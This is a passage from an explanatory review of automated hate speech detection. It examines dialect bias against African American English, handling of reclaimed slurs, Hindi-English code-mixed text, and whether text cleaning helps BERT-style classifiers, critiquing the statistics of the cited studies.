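| Tweets found with ten keywords (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Tweets found with 17 hateful terms (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
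| Same collection, labelled by activists (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |

The first dataset is the one that Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues built in 2017 to separate hate speech from offensive language.

The tweets in this comparison were unlabelled, so the higher flag rates don't prove the flags were wrong. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, measured errors on labelled tweets instead. They trained neural classifiers on the 2017 lexicon dataset and the 2018 dataset. Among tweets that belonged to other classes, the classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled 46.3% of AAE tweets and 9.0% of white-aligned tweets as offensive. For the "abusive" label in the 2018 data, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. The opposite error was more common for white-aligned tweets. Among tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, the classifier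 trained on the 2018 data labelled 30.5% of white-aligned tweets as normal, but only 4.2% of AAE tweets.

Sap and colleagues then checked tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. Tweets by Black authors were about 1.5 times as likely to get the "offensive" label. This gap is smaller, but measuring it didn't rely on the dialect program. It is probably smaller because many Black authors write in standard English much of the time.

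### Labels, sampling or the model?

Researchers disagree about the cause, and Sap and colleagues stress the labels. They asked crowd workers to rate 1,351 tweets, and told some of them the tweet's likely dialect or the author's likely race. Workers without this information said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend somebody, compared with 33.1% for those who knew the dialect and 30.1% for those who considered race. Annotators' judgements therefore depend partly on what they know about the speaker. The experiment doesn't show which ratings were right, and some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues also didn't train a detector on the new ratings, so it is unclear how much of the gap better labels would remove.

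Davidson and colleagues attribute the gap more to sampling than to annotators, although they expect annotator bias too. Collecting tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon brings in many AAE tweets because some of those terms are common in everyday AAE. In the resulting training data, AAE appears mostly in tweets labelled offensive. To check how far particular words explain the gap, they repeated their comparison using only tweets that contained a reclaimed spelling of a racial slur. The gap reversed for the classifier trained on the 2017 lexicon data, which labelled 57.8% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of white-aligned ones.

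But that word can't account for the overall gap. It appears in only 2.25% of black-aligned tweets, and a common sexist insult that they also tested appears in 1.7%. Without the tweets containing either word, the classifier would still flag black-aligned tweets more than twice as often. Other profanity and harmless features of the dialect may each explain some of the rest.

Biased labelling and sampling could explain the twofold gap in the activist-labelled dataset equally well. Davidson and colleagues take the gap as a sign that activists may be biased too, but the activists labelled tweets from the same keyword search as before. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found topics in the 2018 dataset that were both unusually common in AAE and unusually likely to be labelled "abusive", which could also result from either cause.

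The type of model seems to matter less, since both word counting and a neural network produced the gap. But a model can make a bias in its data worse. The classifier that wrongly flagged 46.3% of AAE tweets was scored against its own dataset's labels, so biased labels in the test data can't explain those errors. Most likely, sampling and labelling link the dialect to offence, and the model then applies that link too widely.

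The two groups may also differ in how often they swear or insult people, which could contribute to the gap in flag rates. Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule this out, and Sap and colleagues assume that neither dialect is more toxic on average. The difference in wrong flags is harder to explain this way, because it covers only tweets that annotators had judged not to fit the label.

### Remedies for dialect bias

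Telling annotators about dialect is one remedy, but it requires new labels. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training instead. They trained a second classifier to predict dialect from the detector's internal representation of a post, and trained the detector to predict the label while making the second classifier less accurate. They report that this substantially reduced false alarms on AAE with little effect on hate speech detection.

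Removing dialect information from a detector makes reclaimed words harder to interpret, because dialect is one of the few clues in a post to who is speaking, and the same word can be friendly or hostile depending on the speaker. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective gave a greeting with a reclaimed slur a toxicity score of 90%, compared with 7% for "What's up, bro!" Ignoring dialect might stop a detector from penalising the rest of the greeting, but it wouldn't help the detector recognise the slur as friendly.

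### Reclaimed slurs in recent systems

Platforms are now replacing Perspective with LLMs that follow a written policy that could, in principle, make an exception for reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general LLMs and four moderation models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had labeled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed, so always answering "reclaimed" would achieve that accuracy. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt included detailed definitions.

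The systems' agreement with the community's majority judgement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, on which nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. That result is weak evidence about ordinary moderation, because WildGuard is designed to check requests to chatbots and these were social media posts.

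The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models because annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. A model could reasonably label the same post derogatory if it treated the author as an outsider. The models Chance and Chang tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

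Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved four systems but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. Google's ShieldGemma gained the most overall, with its F1 for reclaimed uses rising from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy included a line allowing reclaimed language. Its average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang interpret this as the model becoming less strict in general, although the larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that it partly distinguished the two uses. The new line also made ShieldGemma more likely to miss real abuse.

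## What happens when a post mixes languages?

A post that mixes languages can also contain almost every other kind of non-standard text. For example, this harmless sentence is in Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English: "Yaar, kal ke songs bohot mast the, full paisa vasool!" It means "Mate, yesterday's songs were really great, totally worth the money!"

| Part | What it is | Why it is difficult |
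|---|---|---|
| "songs", "full" | English words | The grammar around them is Hindi |
| "bohot" | Hindi for "very" | People also write "bahut", "bohut" and "bht" |
| "mast" | Hindi slang for "great" | In English, a mast is part of a ship |
| "the" | Hindi for "were" | It looks like the commonest word in English |
| "paisa vasool" | Slang, literally "money recovered" | A word-for-word reading misses the praise |

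Misreading one word can also obscure the meaning of another. In Hindi, "kal" can mean "yesterday" or "tomorrow". If only the verb "the" ("were") shows which is meant, a model that treats "the" as the English article also loses the tense.

The Hindi word for "very" has one standard spelling in Devanagari, the language's usual script. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) points out that spelling in Latin script varies widely, which makes it harder for a tokeniser to split words sensibly. *Contextual Misogyny Detection in Code-Mixed Hindi-English* (Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid, 2026) lists this inconsistent spelling as one difficulty in detecting misogyny in Hinglish.

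### Why knowing both languages is not enough

Multilingual BERT (mBERT) learned Hindi from Wikipedia articles in Devanagari, so anything it learned about the Hindi word for "very" is tied to the Devanagari spelling. When a post spells the word in Latin letters, as "bohot", the tokenizer splits it into fragments that mBERT learned mainly from other languages. The neighbouring words could still indicate the meaning, but Wikipedia articles rarely change language mid-sentence, so mBERT had few training examples in which Hindi words help to interpret English ones. XLM-R has a slight advantage because its training text includes some romanised Hindi.

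Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Here Nor There*, measured how well such models connect a mixed sentence with its translations:

1. They merged three public collections into 21,139 sentences, each in Hinglish, English and Devanagari Hindi. Google Translate supplied the Hindi where it was missing.
2. They ran every version through an encoder to get its list of numbers.
3. They compared each sentence's numbers with those of its true translation and of ten other sentences of similar length, and checked whether the true translation was the closest match. Guessing would succeed 9% of the time.

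The table shows the percentage of correct matches, averaged over both directions. The "Hing" models are versions of mBERT and XLM-R further pretrained on Hinglish. For those marked "Mixed", the further pretraining also included Hindi in Devanagari.

| Model | English and Hindi | English and Hinglish | Hindi and Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 54 | 49 | 33 |
| Hing-mBERT | 33 | 62 | 27 |
| Hing-mBERT-Mixed | 51 | 64 | 49 |
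| XLM-R | 57 | 51 | 39 |
| Hing-RoBERTa | 21 | 69 | 20 |
| Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed | 84 | 90 | 75 |

mBERT and XLM-R match English with Hindi more often than they match either language with the mixture. Hinglish is also closer to English than to Hindi, probably because the two share a script and many words. The gap between the first two columns may be slightly too large, since a machine translation tends to follow its source closely.

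Mazumder and colleagues describe a trade-off in which pretraining on Hinglish brings Hinglish closer to English but weakens the link between English and Hindi. The trade-off seems to come from the script more than the mixing. Hing-RoBERTa, whose extra pretraining used only Latin script, matched English with Hindi just 21% of the time, but Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed improved on XLM-R in all three columns.

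### A dataset of Hindi-English tweets

Researchers need labelled posts to test whether these differences affect detection. Bohra, Vijay and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Hindi-English Code-Mixed Social Media Text for Hate Speech Detection*, built what they describe as the first such resource for Hinglish. They collected 112,718 tweets by searching Twitter for keywords and hashtags about subjects such as politics, protests and riots. They removed noisy tweets and those in a single language, which left 4,575, and labelled 1,661 of these as hate speech. The version that Mazumder and colleagues used has 4,567 tweets, 1,656 of them hateful.

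The best classifier in the 2018 study was a support vector machine, an older method that learns from counts of features such as words and punctuation marks. Its accuracy was 71.7%, only eight points better than calling every tweet harmless. It reached 71.6% using only sequences of one to three characters. Different spellings of a word can share some of these sequences, as "bohot" and "bohut" share "boh".

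Two annotators labelled every tweet, and their agreement was 0.982 out of a possible 1. If both called about 36% of the tweets hateful, they disagreed on only about 40 tweets. This shows that they applied the same rule, but it doesn't show that the rule picks out hate speech. In Bohra and colleagues' two examples of hate speech, one writer wants to kill a manager and the other wants a rapist hanged. Both examples are violent, but neither attacks anyone for their identity, so a detector trained on this dataset learns a wider category than hate speech.

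### Hate speech in conversations

The reply "bilkul sahi" ("quite right") is harmless under a tweet about cricket but not under one that calls for violence against a minority. In 2021, HASOC (Hate Speech and Offensive Content), a series of competitions on English, German and Indian languages, introduced a task on Hindi-English conversations. *HarmPot* (2024) lists a 2022 sequel that also covered German.

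*Battling Hateful Content in Indic Languages HASOC '21* (2021) describes one team's entry. The team gave XLM-R each reply along with the tweet it answered and any comment in between. Their best system for the mixed-language task scored about 0.70, and standardising the text first made only a marginal difference.

HASOC's labels cause problems too. The main task in *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) puts hate speech, offensive language and profanity in a single class, so a tweet can belong to it because of one swear word. A second task separates the three, but one of the overview's examples of hate is a tweet, apparently in African American English, that contains a reclaimed spelling of a racial slur.

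In *On Importance of Code-Mixed Embeddings for Hate Speech Identification*, Jagdale and colleagues (2024) counted the kinds of hate in part of the Hindi-English data: 248 examples of racial or ethnic hate, 159 political, 67 gender-based and 173 others. About a quarter are political, but the United Nations' definition doesn't list political opinion among its identity factors. They also found that HingBERT, which was trained on Hinglish, beat ordinary BERT. BERT is an English model, so the advantage might come from exposure to any Hindi, rather than to mixed-language text specifically.

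### Does closer alignment improve detection?

Mazumder and colleagues tried to improve the encoders by training them further on about 80% of their three-way sentences. They added a penalty for placing translations far apart:

total loss = usual pretraining loss + 0.05 × average distance

The distance between two versions of a sentence is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. The average covers all three language pairs.

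They then fine-tuned each model on Bohra and colleagues' Hinglish tweets and tested it on 457 others and on Hindi translations of those 457. The table gives macro-F1 without and with the alignment stage, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Hinglish tweets, without | Hinglish tweets, with | Hindi translations, without | Hindi translations, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.537 | 0.643 |
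| Hing-mBERT | 0.698 | 0.656 | 0.389 | 0.514 |
| Hing-mBERT-Mixed | 0.696 | 0.692 | 0.611 | 0.648 |
| XLM-R | 0.679 | 0.697 | 0.607 | 0.686 |
| Hing-RoBERTa | 0.726 | 0.687 | 0.389 | 0.661 |
| Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed | 0.697 | 0.722 | 0.627 | 0.672 |

Alignment helped all six models with the Hindi translations, but only two of them with the Hinglish tweets. Mazumder and colleagues measure "consistency", which is higher when a model's average score across the Hinglish, English and Hindi versions is high and its scores vary little between them. Consistency rose for every model, mainly because of the Hindi translations. Higher consistency is useful for a platform that wants one detector for all three kinds of post, but it is not evidence of better detection on mixed text.

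The score of 0.389 is what a program would get by labelling every post harmless. After pretraining on romanised text and fine-tuning on Hinglish tweets, Hing-mBERT and Hing-RoBERTa apparently could no longer detect hate speech written in Devanagari.

Pretraining on mixed text did help with the original tweets. Without alignment, the four Hing models beat the models they came from by two to five points. Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed matched translations best but was not the best detector. It beat XLM-R by only about two points, a small lead on 457 tweets.

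### Can separate languages replace mixed training data?

Labelled posts in a single language are much easier to find than mixed ones. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026) cites an experiment in which a detector trained on separate Hindi and English posts reached an F1 of 0.60 on Hinglish, compared with 0.63 when the training data also included mixed posts.

Mazumder and colleagues also fine-tuned their encoders on English translations of the tweets and tested them on the Hinglish originals. Hing-RoBERTa scored 0.726, the same as when it was trained on Hinglish, while XLM-R scored one point lower than with Hinglish training and mBERT nine points lower. The models would probably do worse on other tweets, because the training and test tweets came from the same keyword search and so covered similar topics.

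In *Word-Level Detection of Code-Mixed Hate Speech with Multilingual Domain Transfer*, Niederreiter and Gromann (2025) ran a similar comparison for German and English. Their models label each word as neutral, the start of a hateful expression, or the continuation of one. In the harmless lyric "All the way up von der Mittelschicht" ("from the middle class"), every word is neutral. They fine-tuned XLM-R in three ways and gave three LLMs the same task without training them for it. One test set has 131 sentences from German rap lyrics, and the other has 150 sentences from several sources.

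| Model | Labelled sentences in its dataset | F1, rap lyrics | F1, several sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, German only | 585 | 72.4 | 65.5 |
| XLM-R, separate German and English | 1,810 | 82.7 | 81.4 |
| XLM-R, mixed German-English | 250 | 59.2 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | None | 60.7 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 62.5 | 50.2 |
| Mistral Large | None | 80.7 | 59.6 |

Niederreiter and Gromann conclude that fine-tuning on the separate languages works better than fine-tuning on mixed text. But the model trained on separate languages had about seven times as many labelled sentences, which could explain the result just as well. They acknowledge the difference in size. A fair comparison would use equal amounts of each kind of data.

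Some of the LLMs' errors were about where an expression ends. GPT-4o often marked neutral words after an insult as part of it, while the other two models rarely marked any word as a continuation. These mistakes might not matter if the task were to label the whole post. The test also measures offensive language more than hate speech, because the labels cover explicit swear words but not hostility expressed in ordinary words.

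*Enhanced Hate Speech Detection in Indonesian-English Code-Mixed Texts Using XLM-RoBERTa* (Dinarta and Wicaksana) reports 99.6% accuracy on 2,760 test posts after training XLM-R on 24,844. On 100 additional, more realistic posts, the model's F1 was 90.9%. The near-perfect accuracy probably means that the main test set closely resembled the training data. The dataset also includes posts entirely in Indonesian or English, so the accuracy isn't for mixed text alone. The 100 extra posts are a better guide to real use, but the sample is so small that the true F1 could easily be several points higher or lower.

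### Large language models and mixed text

Mixed languages can lower the scores of LLMs too. *CodeMixBench* (Yang and Chai, 2025) tested LLMs on eight tasks, none of them hate speech detection, in 18 languages. For a test of general knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo combined English questions with their translations, swapping words only where both grammars allowed it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

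| Language mixed with English | GPT-4o | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 61.5 |
| Spanish | 86.3 | 60.0 |
| German | 84.6 | 58.0 |
| Chinese | 83.0 | 46.8 |
| Hindi | 82.1 | 44.6 |
| Bengali | 78.3 | 39.2 |
| Tamil | 70.8 | 39.1 |

Mixing English with a closely related language did little harm. Yang and Chai attribute the larger losses to differences between the languages and to a shortage of training text. The shortage can't be the only reason, because Chinese and Spanish each make up between 4% and 5% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, yet Llama 2 lost 15 points with Chinese and less than two with Spanish.

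The benchmark also can't show how much of the loss comes from mixing. Yang and Chai give no scores for questions entirely in Tamil, for example, so GPT-4o may simply be worse at Tamil. Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) say in *Indi-RomCoM* that CodeMixBench uses only native scripts, whereas people often write such mixtures in Latin letters.

Das and colleagues tested 19 LLMs on romanised Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil, each mixed with English. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.7% across seven tasks in English and 61.2% on the most heavily mixed text. Showing the models three examples raised accuracy by seven or eight points, but the gap between English and mixed text remained.

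Toxicity detection was among the weakest tasks, with most models scoring below 50%, and Das and colleagues call this a critical safety gap. Their evidence is weak. The toxicity posts were mixed much more heavily than those in the other tasks. Even at the lightest setting, about 85% of their English words had been replaced, compared with 3% in the sentiment task. If the labels are balanced, as Das and colleagues report, a score below 50% is worse than guessing, so refusals or badly formatted answers may have counted as errors. The results table also lists identical scores for Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B in every column, which casts further doubt on the results.

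### Translating or transliterating first

A developer can transliterate or translate posts during preprocessing instead of adapting the model. Transliteration rewrites words in another script without changing the language. In the sentence about the songs, a program would first have to identify "the" as Hindi and "full" as English. It could then turn "bohot", "bahut" and "bht" into the same Devanagari word, which mBERT has learned, but it would leave the slang unchanged.

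Translation puts the whole post into one language, so a developer can use an ordinary English detector, but the translator can introduce mistakes. A literal translation of "paisa vasool" would give the detector "money recovered". Even an accurate translation can lose information about hostility. Hindi has three common words for "you", all of which become "you" in English. The most familiar, "tu", can be affectionate with a friend and insulting to a stranger. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, warn that such losses of social and cultural meaning can lead to unfair moderation and the removal of harmless posts from marginalised groups.

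Mazumder and colleagues' experiments allow a direct test of translation, although that wasn't their purpose. The table gives macro-F1 for models trained and tested on the same version of the tweets, without the alignment stage.

| Model | Original Hinglish | English translation | Hindi translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.671 | 0.629 | 0.665 |
| Hing-mBERT | 0.698 | 0.688 | 0.636 |
| Hing-mBERT-Mixed | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.695 |
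| XLM-R | 0.679 | 0.689 | 0.685 |
| Hing-RoBERTa | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.671 |
| Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed | 0.697 | 0.728 | 0.720 |

Translating into English made no difference on average. The mean of the six scores is 0.695 for both the original tweets and the English translations, and 0.679 for the Hindi translations. The conditions favoured translation. The prompt for the translating model, Qwen2.5-72B, included an instruction to preserve each tweet's aggression, and it appears to have included the correct label, which a real system wouldn't have. It also included an instruction to translate everything, because hateful text can trigger refusals. An LLM translating posts for a platform might refuse some of those that most need checking.

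Most evidence on transliteration comes from tasks other than hate speech detection. Mazumder and Anil cite a study of sentiment in Arabizi (romanised Arabic), in which automatic conversion to Arabic script gave an F1 of 76%, compared with 78% for conversion by hand, so the program's errors had little effect. In other studies they review, transliteration worked better than translation for answering mixed-language questions, while translation helped with sentiment. They suggest that the best choice depends on the task and the script, but found no study that tests this.

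The best direction for transliteration may also depend on the model. Gupta and colleagues describe research in which converting text from other scripts into Latin letters improved LLMs' results because it increased the overlap with English, their main training language. For mBERT, which was trained on Hindi in Devanagari, the same conversion would remove the most familiar word forms.

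## Does cleaning the text first help?

Developers often clean posts before classifying them to make them more like the model's training text. Cleaning sometimes helps older classifiers that count words. For BERT and RoBERTa, most cleaning steps change the score by less than a percentage point, and many of those changes are probably due to chance. Cleaning can also remove the part of a post that made it hateful.

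### What each step discards

| Step | Example | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Replace emoji with a description | "late 🙄" becomes "late face with rolling eyes" | Any meaning that differs from the official name |
| Replace emoji with a placeholder | "late EMOJI" | Which emoji it was |
| Delete emoji | "late" | Any sign that there was an emoji |
| Split hashtags | "#NeverAgain" becomes "Never Again" | The sign that the words were a tag |
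| Lower-case | "tell US" becomes "tell us" | Shouting, and the difference between a country and a pronoun |
| Shorten stretched words | "pizzaaa" becomes "pizza" | Emphasis |
| Correct spelling | "nuffin" becomes "nothing" | Dialect and tone |
| Replace names and links with placeholders | "@sam hi" becomes "USER hi" | Whom the post addresses, or where the link leads |

BERT's tokeniser already turns every emoji into the same unknown token, so a placeholder gives BERT little new information. Of the three emoji steps, only a description adds more. But each emoji gets the same description in every post, so 🙏 becomes "folded hands", its official name, whether the writer means "please" or "thank you".

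Stretched words are hard to shorten correctly. *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) describes a program that turns "yeeeessss" into "yes". Cutting every run of repeated letters to one letter would do this, but it would also turn "Gooood" into "God". Keeping two letters would produce "Good", but it would turn "yeeeessss" into "yeess". The program needs a dictionary to choose the right spelling, and dictionaries often lack slang.

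Spelling correctors have the same problem and could easily turn "nuffin" into "muffin". On NoisyHate, the best corrector restored only about three-quarters of the altered words.

Replacing names and links with placeholders is the least controversial cleaning step, partly because it protects privacy. OLID's tweets already contain these placeholders. The choice of placeholder can matter. Liu and colleagues, who won OffensEval 2019, changed OLID's "URL" to "http" because some pretrained models had no embedding for "URL". They also shortened long runs of user names to three.

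The order of the cleaning steps matters too. If a program deletes digits before it expands abbreviations, "gr8" becomes "gr" and can no longer be expanded to "great". Lower-casing a hashtag before splitting it removes the capitals that mark where the words begin.

### How a program splits "#LunaticLeft"

The easiest way to split joined words is to cut before each capital letter, which turns "LunaticLeft" into "Lunatic Left". This needs no dictionary but relies on the writer's capitals. *Examining the Effects of Preprocessing on the Detection of Offensive Language* (Reimann and Dakota, 2021) used this method on German tweets, where it split the party name AfD into "Af" and "D" and left "Verhöhnungder" ("mockery of the") as one word because the writer hadn't capitalised "der".

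A program needs another method for "#lunaticleft". One common approach uses word frequencies:

1. Consider the ways of cutting the letters into words. Eleven letters have ten gaps, and each gap may or may not be a cut, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. Most of them contain strings that aren't words.
2. Score each possibility by multiplying the frequencies of its words in a large body of text.
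3. Keep the one with the highest score.

Suppose that "left" makes up 500 of every million words, "luna" 3, and "lunatic" and "tic" 2 each. (These numbers are invented.) The scores are then:

"lunatic left" = 0.000002 × 0.0005 = 1 × 10⁻⁹

"luna tic left" = 0.000003 × 0.000002 × 0.0005 = 3 × 10⁻¹⁵

The first score is over 300,000 times as high. Each extra word multiplies the score by another small number, so the method avoids needless cuts. The program saves the best split of each shorter string and reuses it, so it doesn't have to work through all 1,024 possibilities separately.

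A simpler method takes the longest dictionary word at the start of the hashtag, then repeats this with the remaining letters. It also gets "lunatic left" right, but it would turn "#themessage" into "themes sage". "The message" scores higher on word frequency because "the" is so common.

Liu and colleagues split hashtags such as "#LunaticLeft" to expose the insults hidden inside them. Splitting also changes how a model tokenizes the words. In Reimann and Dakota's study, one German BERT model divided "HambacherForst", the name of a forest, into four tokens, ending in "##For" and "##st". When the hashtag was split first, the model kept "Forst" ("forest") as a single token.

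### Two BERT systems at OffensEval 2019

OffensEval 2019 seems to offer a direct test of cleaning. Liu and colleagues turned emoji into words and split hashtags before fine-tuning BERT, and came first. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *BNU-HKBU UIC NLP Team 2 at SemEval-2019 Task 6*, also fine-tuned BERT but left the tweets unchanged, and came sixth.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
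|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled correctly, of 860 | 742 | 732 |
| Offensive tweets caught, of 240 | 179 | 158 |
| Inoffensive tweets wrongly flagged, of 620 | 57 | 46 |
| Accuracy | 0.863 | 0.851 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

The gap is ten tweets. The standard error of an accuracy score measures how much it would typically vary between random test sets of the same size:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of tweets) = √(0.86 × 0.14 / 860) ≈ 0.012

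That is about ten tweets, so the gap is about one standard error of a single score.

Because both systems labelled the same tweets, a sharper test is to compare them only on the tweets that one got right and the other got wrong. The totals in the table imply at least 32 such tweets, because the winner got 21 more of the offensive tweets right and 11 fewer of the inoffensive ones. A split of 21 to 11 is the best case for the winner. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the winner was better.

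The gap in macro-F1 looks larger because the winning system flagged more tweets (236 against 204). This raised its recall on the smaller class, which counts for half the score. Wu and colleagues might have closed some of the gap by lowering their threshold.

Even a clearly higher score wouldn't show that cleaning helped. The teams trained their models separately, and differences in the random starting values or the choice of training tweets can easily change ten labels. Liu and colleagues also made several changes to the text at once and didn't report a score for BERT without them. The choice of model mattered far more, as their simple linear classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.750 on the same test set, almost eight points below BERT.

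Wu and colleagues did compare several versions of the text, using part of the training data:

| Text | Accuracy | Difference in tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.8184 | |
| User names, links and symbols removed | 0.8126 | −4 |
| Emoji replaced with official names | 0.8081 | −7 |
| Same, with chosen emotion words for 97 emoji | 0.7960 | −15 |

The last column is based on the assumption that they tested on 5% of the 13,240 training tweets, or 662. They suggest that translation hurts because emoji change meaning with context.

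This comparison is better because little else changed, but it is also small. The standard error is about 1.5 points, or ten tweets. Only about 10% of OLID's tweets contain emoji, so roughly 64 of the 662 would have contained any. Some of the 15 lost tweets probably had no emoji and changed label because the model was retrained. Otherwise, translation would have caused errors in almost a quarter of the tweets it altered. "Unchanged" is also slightly misleading, since Wu and colleagues used an uncased BERT, which lower-cases all text.

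*problemConquero at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) describes a team that gave RoBERTa raw tweets. The team also dropped preprocessing when using BERT to identify an insult's target, because the combinations of steps they tried did poorly on validation data. Many papers still apply several cleaning steps without testing them separately. *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025), for example, turns emoji into words, splits hashtags, lower-cases the text, and removes user names, links and most punctuation. It compares two models on the cleaned text, so it can't show whether the cleaning helped either model.

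### Testing 26 steps one at a time

A 2023 comparison tested 26 cleaning steps separately (an ablation), using six kinds of classifier and four Twitter datasets. Three of the classifiers count words, one is an older neural network, and the other two are BERT and RoBERTa. One of the datasets, the 2017 collection by Davidson and colleagues, was split into two tasks: telling hate speech from harmless tweets, and telling offensive tweets from harmless ones. This removes the difficult distinction between hateful and merely offensive tweets, so scores on both tasks are very high.

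The table shows how many percentage points F1 changes when one cleaning step is added. BERT comes first in each cell and RoBERTa second. The starting point is lower-cased text for BERT and raw text for RoBERTa. F1 here is an average over classes that, unlike macro-F1, gives larger classes more weight.

| Step | 2017 data, hate | 2017 data, offensive | HASOC 2020 | OLID | HatEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
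| Starting F1 | 93.9, 93.5 | 96.6, 96.7 | 89.7, 89.8 | 80.8, 80.0 | 70.1, 70.1 |
| Emoji deleted | – | – | +0.5, −0.4 | −0.1, +0.7 | +1.2, −0.8 |
| Emoji as placeholder | – | – | +0.1, +0.1 | −0.1, +1.1 | +0.8, −0.9 |
| Emoji as words | – | – | +0.3, −0.1 | 0.0, +0.2 | +0.5, −0.7 |
| Hashtags deleted | +2.0, +0.4 | −0.1, −0.2 | +0.2, 0.0 | −0.4, +0.2 | +0.7, −0.3 |
| Hashtags split | −0.2, −0.3 | +0.1, −0.9 | +0.5, −0.4 | −0.4, −3.4 | −0.1, −1.6 |
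| Spelling corrected | −0.4, −0.6 | 0.0, −1.0 | −0.1, −0.3 | −0.4, +0.5 | +0.2, −2.3 |
| Repeated letters cut | −0.4, +0.5 | 0.0, +0.1 | +0.2, +0.4 | −0.3, +0.2 | +0.8, −0.2 |

Turning emoji into words made almost no difference, and deleting them did about as well. Emoji may still carry information about hate, but they appear in only 7% to 14% of the tweets in these three datasets, so even a large effect on those tweets would barely change the overall score. Many of those emoji are also probably unrelated to the label.

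Splitting hashtags lowered RoBERTa's score on all five sets. The comparison's explanation is that hashtags work best as whole units. Bad splits could also explain the losses, because the splitting program used an English dictionary and preferred long words. One bad run probably inflated the largest loss, on OLID. Each score is an average of three runs on different parts of the data, and on OLID the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.7 to 2.8 points when hashtags were split.

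Spelling correction did not help BERT and mostly lowered RoBERTa's scores. The drops on HatEval are weak evidence, though, because scores on that dataset varied by six to eight points between runs.

BERT's F1 on HASOC fell from 89.7 to 83.9 without lower-casing. The comparison used uncased BERT, whose vocabulary has no capital letters, so capitalised words presumably became unknown tokens. Replacing swear words with a placeholder lowered RoBERTa's score on all five datasets, by up to 2.7 points. The same change raised BERT's score on four of the five, perhaps because the placeholder still shows that the tweet contained a swear word.

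The step with the best average result over all classifiers was expanding contractions, such as "can't" to "can not". This is a surprising winner, and there are two reasons to distrust it. Much of its lead comes from one BERT score on the hate half of the 2017 data, which jumped from 93.86 to 96.67. The table gives exactly 96.67 for the offensive half as well, so it could be a copying error. The published list of replacements also expands "'ll" to "will not". If the program used that list, it turned "I'll help" into "I will not help" and still came first. (The main text gives the correct expansion, so the mistake may only be in the list.)

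### Why good steps don't add up

The comparison then tested two combinations of the steps that had helped. One used the steps that had raised a classifier's score on the dataset being tested, and the other used those that had raised its score on most datasets. Both combinations lowered the scores of BERT and RoBERTa on all five datasets. BERT's largest drop was 4.5 points, on HASOC.

Many of the small gains from single steps were probably luck, because if the steps had really helped, at least some of the combinations should have helped too. With 22 optional steps and five sets, a fair number will show a gain by chance, so choosing steps by their gains selects lucky results rather than useful steps. Each step also discards a little information, so combining steps discards more.

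Cleaning improved the three word-counting classifiers in 12 of 30 cases. Random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, benefited most, with F1 on HatEval rising from 61.8 to 64.4. Cleaning can help such classifiers more because they treat every spelling as a separate word. Merging "yeees" with "yes", for example, gives them more examples of one word. BERT depends less on cleaning because it can use word pieces and context.

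An earlier comparison, from 2021, is more favourable to cleaning, but it didn't include BERT or any similar model. It tested 12 cleaning steps on three datasets, using five older classifiers and three neural networks. Lemmatisation, which reduces words to their dictionary form, and lower-casing worked best. Removing punctuation was among the worst steps. The recommended sequence uses all 12 steps, including removing links and symbols, replacing emoticons, expanding abbreviations and correcting spelling. It was chosen from eight sequences after the results were known, which makes it look better than it would on new data.

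Its scores also suggest that some of the networks were unstable. On the 2017 data, a support vector machine that counted single words scored between 0.626 and 0.637 whatever the cleaning step. A convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, ranged from 0.499 to 0.713. Its lowest score came from shortening stretched words (turning "loooove" into "love"), which cut its F1 by 11 points. That dataset has 4,821 stretched words in about 25,000 tweets, so at least four in five tweets didn't contain one. A bad training run seems more likely than the cleaning step to have caused a drop that large.

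### The same step can have opposite effects

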